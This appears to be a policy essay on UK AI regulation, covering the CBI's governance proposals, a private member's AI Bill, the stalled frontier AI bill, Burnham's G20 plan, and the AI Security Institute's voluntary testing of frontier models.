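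In autumn 2026 Narayan claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the position. Developers can train on their own or licensed material, and those who copy without permission are more likely to face a civil claim than a prosecution. The closest test of the law so far was Getty Images' case against Stability AI, but Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

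The CBI tells companies to ask suppliers about training data, intellectual property and liability before signing a contract. The advice is sensible, but a small firm has little chance of persuading a large AI company to change its standard terms.

### The case for a cross-sector act

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced an AI (Regulation) Bill in 2023. *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, his one-page briefing from February 2026, says the Bill would set up an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor risks across the economy. The Bill would also put principles such as safety, fairness and transparency into law, and strengthen obligations on labelling and auditing. When Holmes made the case in the House of Lords in June 2026, his first example was recruitment. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he said young people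 were missing out on shortlists without knowing that AI had rejected them.

Like the CBI's old Governance Hub, Holmes's AI Authority would coordinate regulators and look for gaps, but only the Authority would have a statutory basis. Holmes thinks it needs one because regulators need not follow voluntary principles and some fields have no competent regulator. He asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, what happens in those fields. She replied that consistency is not always the first priority and that regulators know their own markets, which did not answer the question. "No wrong door" doesn't answer it either, since it only works if some regulator covers the field.

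Some business speakers agree with Holmes. Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call* covers the launch of his briefing, where Erin Young of the Institute of Directors described much the same uncertainty as the CBI. "Businesses don't fear regulation," she said. "They fear uncertainty." According to Young, directors are under pressure to adopt AI quickly but are responsible if it goes wrong, and small firms cannot afford the legal advice that large ones can.

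Young also asked who is liable when an AI system causes harm, which a map of regulators will not show. The CBI points to a statement on liability for AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The statement may help, but it cannot bind a court as an Act can. Holmes does not list liability rules among his Bill's provisions, so the Bill might not settle the question either.

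The objections to a new act are partly practical. Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative peer, argued in the same debate that more red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments over startups. That is a serious risk with any detailed law. But Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, suggested a fairly short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles, which is close to the duty the CBI rejected in 2023. Such an Act would keep the sector-led model and be far lighter than the EU's AI Act.

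### The 72% and the voluntary code

The CBI cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72% of the public said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed its use. The CBI concludes that "well-designed governance" helps adoption. It proposes exploring a voluntary Responsible AI Adoption Code and a public pledge, which an independent convener would develop with businesses, workers, civil society and the government. The first version would offer shared principles, plain guidance and self-assessment.

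Respondents were asked about laws, so the survey offers little direct support for a voluntary code. It doesn't prove that Britain needs a new act either, because some respondents may not have known that data protection and equality law already apply to AI, and better enforcement of those laws might reassure them. But other polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute makes it harder to dismiss the result. Its director, Gaia Marcus, told the launch event that 81% of people support an independent AI regulator, and that they put fairness ahead of economic gains and speed when asked to choose.

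The CBI's best argument for the code is that most firms want to behave responsibly but do not know how. A small company could use a template and worked examples more easily than a new statute. But the evidence that firms are willing comes mainly from the CBI's conversations with businesses, and careless firms are unlikely to volunteer for a taskforce on responsible AI. They are also the least likely to sign a pledge. If the retailer in the example signed the code, it might treat its applicants better, but they would have no new remedy if it broke its promise.

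The CBI says the code should support existing regulation rather than replace it, and the code could equally support a short Act like the one Harper suggested. The CBI's reasons justify trying a code and count against a long, prescriptive statute, but they don't show why regulators should have no legal duty to apply the principles.

The CBI could make the code more credible by having outsiders check what signatories do. Greater Manchester's Good Employment Charter, one of the CBI's models for the code, lets employers start with a written commitment but requires an assessment before full membership. The CBI leaves anything like formal assurance to a possible later stage, if enough firms adopt the code.

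## Binding rules for frontier AI developers and the role of the AI Security Institute

A firm that rents an AI model can check how its own staff use it, but cannot easily find out whether it would help a stranger design a pathogen or break into a power company's network. A code of good practice for business users does not address those risks. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to deal with them through binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the government committed to seeking suitable legislation, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

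### The promised bill and the G20 plan

Press reports give the clearest account of what ministers intended. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* summarised them while the government was still drafting the bill. According to these reports, the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), into an arm's-length body, which the government funds but does not run from day to day.

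At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute, but nothing obliged them to do so. Publicity was about the only sanction available. In May 2024 a Commons committee wanted the next government to name publicly any developer that withheld a model, according to WiredGov.

Much would have depended on how ministers wrote the bill. If each company had still chosen its own tests and pass mark, the law would have stopped it from abandoning a commitment but would not have strengthened a weak one. Independence might have protected AISI's findings from ministers who were courting AI investment, but it would not have given the institute new powers. Without a right of access, AISI would still have had to ask companies for it.

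In its January 2025 reply to Clifford's Action Plan, the government was still promising to consult. That June the Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that it would wait for the next session of Parliament. The session opened in May 2026 without one. In September a government spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), but announced no legislation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called that month for a wide-ranging AI Bill and a single independent oversight body. The government replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Breese described ministers as keen to lead the world on frontier safety but unable to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should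 cover.

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister, has put international agreement first. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham told the United Nations in September that he would use it to seek a single set of global standards. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that he compared the task to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then implemented them at home. Under this approach a domestic law comes later, which postpones Labour's promise without formally dropping it.

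Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November that he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

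The target date is the G20 summit of November 2027. Burnham accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner, but there is no timetable for a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The plan also depends heavily on the United States, where most of the best-known frontier developers are based. Hours before Burnham's speech at the UN, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. By the end of November, Burnham was crediting Trump with the word "guardrails", but this falls short of an American commitment to independent checks.

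### What AISI tests and under what powers

The government founded AISI in 2023 and gave it its present name in February 2025. That month, the technology department told Parliament that AISI worked on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The department said AISI's work did not focus on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

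AISI's researchers try to find out how people could misuse a model. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 2026 they found that two OpenAI tools had broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. AISI also advises ministers. In a letter on 29 November, it warned Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It described this as highly uncertain. Burnham read part of the letter to the Liaison Committee, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange.

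AISI does this work without legal powers over developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report published on 18 November, points out that AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. If AISI thought a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, the developer would decide. By September, as Koopman reported, Anthropic had already declined to give AISI pre-release access to its latest model.

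Narayan, the AI minister, described the government's approach in a written answer in April 2026 (reproduced by Parallel Parliament). He said that nearly all AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to gather evidence on the risks. Regulation at the point of use suits a tool that ranks job applicants, because the employer already answers to regulators. It is much less effective against a criminal who uses a model to write malicious code, because criminals don't seek guidance from regulators.

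Clifford's Plan asked the government to keep supporting AISI and to expand its research on testing models, the basic science of safety and society's resilience. The government agreed. The recommendation concerned research capacity and would not have given AISI any power to compel developers. The government has since provided funding more readily than powers. The 2026 Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier testing, but which also has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

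### The CBI's record from 2023 to 2025

On 26 October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, confirmed that Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI. Benjamin Reid, the CBI's technology and innovation director, welcomed this and the idea of Britain leading international talks. But he said the government had to balance leadership on frontier challenges with immediate support for AI governance and adoption in ordinary firms. In the same statement, the CBI (2023) estimated that adoption could add £38 billion to the economy by 2030. Reid did not say what, if anything, the companies at the summit should be required to do.

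In February 2024 the Conservative government raised the possibility of binding measures for a small number of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. It planned to analyse how capable a system had to be before the new rules applied. The CBI reported this to its members in its explainer, below its own request that regulators be given no new statutory duty on AI. It neither supported nor opposed the measures, and none of the next steps it asked for concerned them. As in 2023, it praised the government's work on global safety and then discussed the many firms that had not yet used AI.

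Labour's promise gave the CBI a reason to be more specific. In its September 2025 call for members' views, the CBI said that the resulting position paper would provide "a united business voice ahead of the AI Bill". This was an ambitious aim, because the CBI had recently failed to find a consensus on copyright. The CBI listed subjects including compliance, international competitiveness and sector-specific problems, but did not mention AISI or the testing of frontier models.

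No published copy of the paper is known, and the CBI does not cite one in the governance chapter of *The Adoption Decade*, where a reader would expect it. The CBI may have circulated the paper privately, held it back when the bill did not arrive, or used the material in the 2026 report. The public record therefore does not show what position on frontier law came out of the 2025 review.

### Responsibility follows control

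The CBI comes closest to a position on developers in *The Adoption Decade*, where it argues that responsibility is clearest when it follows "meaningful control". In its view, developers are generally best placed to handle a model's design, safety evaluation and documentation, while deployers are better placed to handle the data they put in, the systems they connect, human oversight and monitoring.

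Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on a rented model. If the chatbot quotes last year's interest rates because the bank connected it to an old price list, the bank should be responsible. If a weakness in the model lets any user get other people's data from it, the developer is probably the only one that can fix it properly, though the bank still has to decide what data the chatbot can reach. The CBI admits that the boundary between the developer's and deployer's responsibilities is less clear when a deployer retrains or substantially adapts a model. It is even less clear with AI agents, which act on their own and may behave differently after the bank has approved them.

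The CBI's reasoning is sound. Only the developer can assess some of the technical risks, so a law that put too much responsibility on the bank would give it duties it could not carry out. But if the law treated the bank as a passive customer, nobody would deal with the risks the bank had created.

Binding duties on developers would fit this principle well. The CBI compares the principle to data protection law, under which an organisation that decides how to use personal data has different statutory obligations from one that processes the data on its behalf. Parliament could likewise require frontier developers to test their models before release without imposing new duties on the bank.

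But the principle only covers who should do the work, not whether a statute, a contract, a technical standard or the company's own sense of responsibility should make them do it. The CBI's proposals rely on standard documentation and common testing standards, and it says that existing legal obligations remain the baseline "for most use cases". That wording allows for an exception for frontier models, but the CBI doesn't say whether there should be one.

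The CBI's membership may explain its silence. Banks and retailers could gain from a law requiring their suppliers to prove that models are safe, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sit on the Tech and Innovation Committee, might have to comply with it. The CBI has not given this as its reason, but its members would find it hard to agree on a position.

### AISI's results and the assurance market

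The CBI sees AISI mainly as a source of evidence that other organisations could use. It says that AISI already evaluates the most capable models, but that the results still need to be made "legible to the deployers who are expected to rely on them". It wants the government to set up a way of doing this with the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government and the computing institute BCS launched in June 2026. A deployer could then see what AISI and the developer had already tested and focus its own effort on the rest.

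This would save some duplicated work, but perhaps less than the CBI hopes. AISI studies weapons, hacking and serious crime, whereas the bank also wants to know whether its chatbot gives accurate answers about mortgages. AISI's findings on cyber security would probably help the bank most, but they are also among the riskiest to publish in detail, because a description of how researchers broke a model's safeguards could help others do the same.

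While access remains voluntary, developers may be less willing to give AISI a model if their customers will read the findings. AISI could publish short summaries and keep the details private, or Parliament could give it a legal right of access. The CBI does not discuss this choice, and it has expressed no known view on whether AISI should have statutory testing powers or be independent of ministers.

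The CBI's other proposal for AISI concerns AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can rely on them. The CBI distinguishes process assurance, which checks whether a company manages AI properly (for example, against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001), from performance assurance, which checks how a system behaves in a particular setting and is much harder. It wants the government to develop both, using AISI's expertise in evaluation alongside the National Physical Laboratory's Centre for AI Measurement, and says that assurance should remain "voluntary and market-led".

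The government estimates that the British assurance market was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adoption are removed. That would require growth of about 31% a year, which is possible in a field this new, but the figure is better read as an aspiration than a forecast.

The CBI hopes that assurance will become an export strength like audit. The comparison does not fit a voluntary scheme very well, because auditors are guaranteed much of their work by company law, which requires larger firms to have their accounts audited. A voluntary market depends on customers who can insist on evidence. A large bank may be able to do this, but a small firm usually cannot. The CBI's preference for voluntary assurance makes more sense for ordinary business tools, where a compulsory audit could cost more than the tool itself.

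### Legislating now or waiting

The Commons committee makes the fullest case for acting now. It identifies ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and any power to halt a release. It argues that voluntary cooperation cannot fill these gaps, and that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. It also wants stronger safeguards before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them.

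Recent events have strengthened that case. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, though better detection may account for some of the rise. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent evaluation before release to become a standard part of AI development, and likened it to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she compared worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million. The first figure covers global commercial investment and the second covers one institute in one country, but testing is plainly a tiny part of the total.

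The next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued on the BBC for waiting. Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. The United States and China dominate frontier development, and Reynolds feared that a British law could make the country lose access to the best models, including those it needs to defend itself. According to Constantin, officials also worried that AISI might lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

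The officials' version is more convincing. A company that left the British market would lose paying customers, and many leading developers already operate in the EU, which has its own AI law. OpenAI has backed binding British requirements for the few organisations at the frontier, though it presumably wants to influence what they contain. But early access for AISI is voluntary, so a developer can withdraw it and keep selling in Britain. Parliament could make access a condition of sale, but AISI might then receive only what the law specified and lose the informal help that makes testing easier. The present arrangement can also fail, as Anthropic's refusal shows.

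Reynolds's argument also applies to some of the committee's ten gaps more than others. A duty to report incidents or protection for whistleblowers would probably not drive a company out of Britain, but a power to halt a release might. Rules on how a company trains a model and uses it internally would be hardest to enforce, and the committee accepts that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. Internal use includes the AI-assisted development that AISI warned Burnham about, so the case for an international agreement on that risk is strong.

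Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video tools, objects on behalf of ordinary users. He warns in *British AI firm Synthesia warns 'sci-fi' fears risk choking UK tech* (Koopman, 2026) that a British firm adding a model to its customer service could face extra approvals, liability questions and technical restrictions. This is a better argument against a broad AI Act than against a law confined to frontier developers. It could still apply to a narrow law if Parliament defined "frontier" loosely, or set a threshold that ordinary models passed within a year or two.

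The CBI's principle that duties should follow control is a direct answer to Voica, because it would leave safety evaluation with the developer. The CBI also agrees with the committee that people adopt AI more readily when they trust it. Its call for "business-enabling global guardrails" fits Burnham's plan, although the CBI wants Britain to keep its own flexible rules alongside them. The CBI advises firms to plan for a supplier restricting access or withdrawing a model, which is the danger that worries Reynolds, but it does not use that danger as an argument against legislation.

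The CBI has said much less about the powers in dispute. For instance, it supports common international approaches to model evaluation and incident reporting, but it has not said whether a developer that conceals a serious incident should face a penalty.
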